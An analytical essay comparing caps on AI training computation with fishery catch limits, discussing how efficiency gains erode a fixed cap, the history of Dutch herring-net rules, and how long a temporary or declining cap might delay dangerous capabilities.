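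Harm also adds up differently in fishing and AI. Fishing mortality is a sum over all the boats. If a fleet has 100 identical boats and one of them secretly doubles its fishing, mortality rises by 1%. The danger from AI may depend on the most capable model, in which case one developer who ignores the cap can defeat its purpose even if 99 others obey. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, probably do add up across many users, but a cap on the size of training runs mainly addresses the danger from the most capable models.

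A fishery regulator can therefore tolerate errors that average out. An AI regulator would need to keep the cap well below the level it considers dangerous, because a year in which the cap was too strict doesn't make up for one in which it was too loose.

### Fewer places to inspect, for now

AI regulators would have far fewer places to inspect than fishery regulators, at least at first. Ridoux similarly suggests that governments apply environmental rules to a few large operators instead of millions of users.

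Pilz and colleagues explain why this advantage may not last. Better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same computation (the "performance effect") and let other developers build the old model with less (the "access effect"). Cheaper chips increase both effects. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Lowering the cap can offset the performance effect, but because of the access effect, more and more people can build a given model without coming near the original cap. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of computation can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Those users will probably encounter a dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to prepare before others can reproduce it.

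The small number of sites also has to make up for the stricter compliance that an AI cap needs. A fishery can survive a good deal of cheating, such as understated engine power, if the regulator allows for it in the total, whereas a single undeclared data centre might cause an AI cap to fail.

### Would a cap slow innovation?

The first premise assumes that people keep improving their methods under a limit. The Dutch herring fishery is the best-known exception. Hoyle's summary of Poulsen's history says the law prevented technical change, but the history itself supports a weaker claim.

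From the late sixteenth century until 1857, an association of Dutch towns called the College van de Grote Visserij regulated the herring fishery's nets and season. Each crew set about 45 driftnets in a line almost a kilometre and a half long. An inspector in each town measured the meshes with a gauge, and crews could use only nets that carried the inspector's stamp. In the 1840s, crews still set 43 to 46 nets a day, according to logbooks.

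The College wanted to protect its monopoly and the reputation of Dutch salted herring, which sold for more than foreign herring. It was not trying to protect the stock, which fishing at the time was probably too light to affect. The rules did keep the nets much the same for three centuries. The boats also changed little, though this was partly because their owners believed the existing size suited the nets. Poulsen thinks the monopoly discouraged innovation, but leaves open how much it affected boats and gear.

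The rules applied only to the Dutch. Norwegian, Swedish and Scottish crews used cheaper shore-based methods, and by 1850 the Dutch, once Europe's dominant producers, accounted for about 5% of Europe's herring. Poulsen considers falling demand a more likely cause of the early decline than foreign competition, so the freeze on technique doesn't explain all of it. An international freeze on AI training methods would have a similar weakness if a technically capable country didn't join. It would also be much harder to enforce, because inspectors have no tool for measuring a training method.

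A cap on computation restricts research less directly than a freeze would. Whether it slows creep depends partly on what drives progress. Hoyle cites a study of 62 technologies that tested two rules for predicting their costs. Moore's law, in its general form, ties progress to time, and Wright's law ties it to the total amount produced so far. The two predicted costs about equally well, as expected when production grows steadily, because total production then rises in step with time. Under a cap, it could stop doing so.

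Wright's law for compute efficiency would be

efficiency = k × Xʷ

where X is all the computation that developers have ever used and k and w are constants. Suppose X has been growing fourfold a year while efficiency tripled, which makes w about 0.79. If a cap then held yearly use constant, X would grow more and more slowly in percentage terms. Efficiency would rise 1.56-fold in the first year, 1.33-fold in the second and 1.23-fold in the third, or about 2.5-fold in total. If progress depended only on time, it would rise 27-fold. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A cap on individual training runs would also do less to slow progress than this example suggests, because developers could still increase their total use by doing more runs.

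Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computation may slow progress considerably. Methods that depend on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit could keep researchers from discovering them as well as from using them.

How much this matters depends on the level of the cap. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer already had a very large advantage over earlier designs at about 10²² FLOP. An experiment of that size would have used 1% of the operations permitted under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers would miss only methods whose advantage appears above the cap, and those methods can't weaken its effect while it is in force. A limit on a company's total computation for experiments would slow research more.

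A cap could also speed up the search for efficiency, as American export controls may have done in China. Researchers who can't count on getting more computation might look for methods that need far less of it, which they now neglect, and some of those methods might also work better at large scale. Ridoux expects limits on equipment to stimulate research in this way, and mentions satellites and pacemakers, whose designers already work within tight limits on size and power.

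AI companies already have good reasons to save computation, though. A cap might lead them to take on riskier projects with larger possible gains, but there is little evidence on how much more computation they would find ways to save. A cap seems more likely to slow creep than to speed it up, especially if it also limits experiments.

### A cap that only has to buy time

Fishery regulators want fishing to continue indefinitely, so even slow technological creep eventually makes a fixed limit ineffective. Many supporters of an AI cap want only a delay, during which researchers could improve safety methods and governments could prepare. Such a cap may loosen and still work if it doesn't loosen too far before the delay ends.

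Suppose the cap starts at the size of the largest current training run, and a model would become dangerous at a hundred times that run's effective computation. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, developers of notable models have increased their computation about fourfold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective computation grows twelvefold a year without a cap.

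| Rule | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years until it has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12-fold | 1.9 |
| Fixed cap | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Cap halved every year | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| Cap cut to a third every year | None | Never |

Even a fixed cap would gain a little over two years in this example. Halving it every year would gain more than nine, even though that correction is too small. The objection from creep is therefore much weaker against a temporary cap, because an error that would be disastrous over decades may be tolerable over a few years.

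The example depends on knowing how far away the danger is. If a model became dangerous at ten times the current effective computation instead of a hundred, the fixed cap would delay the danger by only about 14 months. The table also leaves out what developers could gain by using more computation to run their models, and it assumes that everyone obeys the cap.

The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and that developers use their most advanced models to build defences, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that having better models would not be enough to defend against them.

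Ending a temporary cap takes as much planning as starting one. If the regulator has cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year for three years, restoring the original number would immediately let developers use 27 times as much effective computation. The regulator could avoid that jump by raising the cap in steps, with each step depending on progress in safety.
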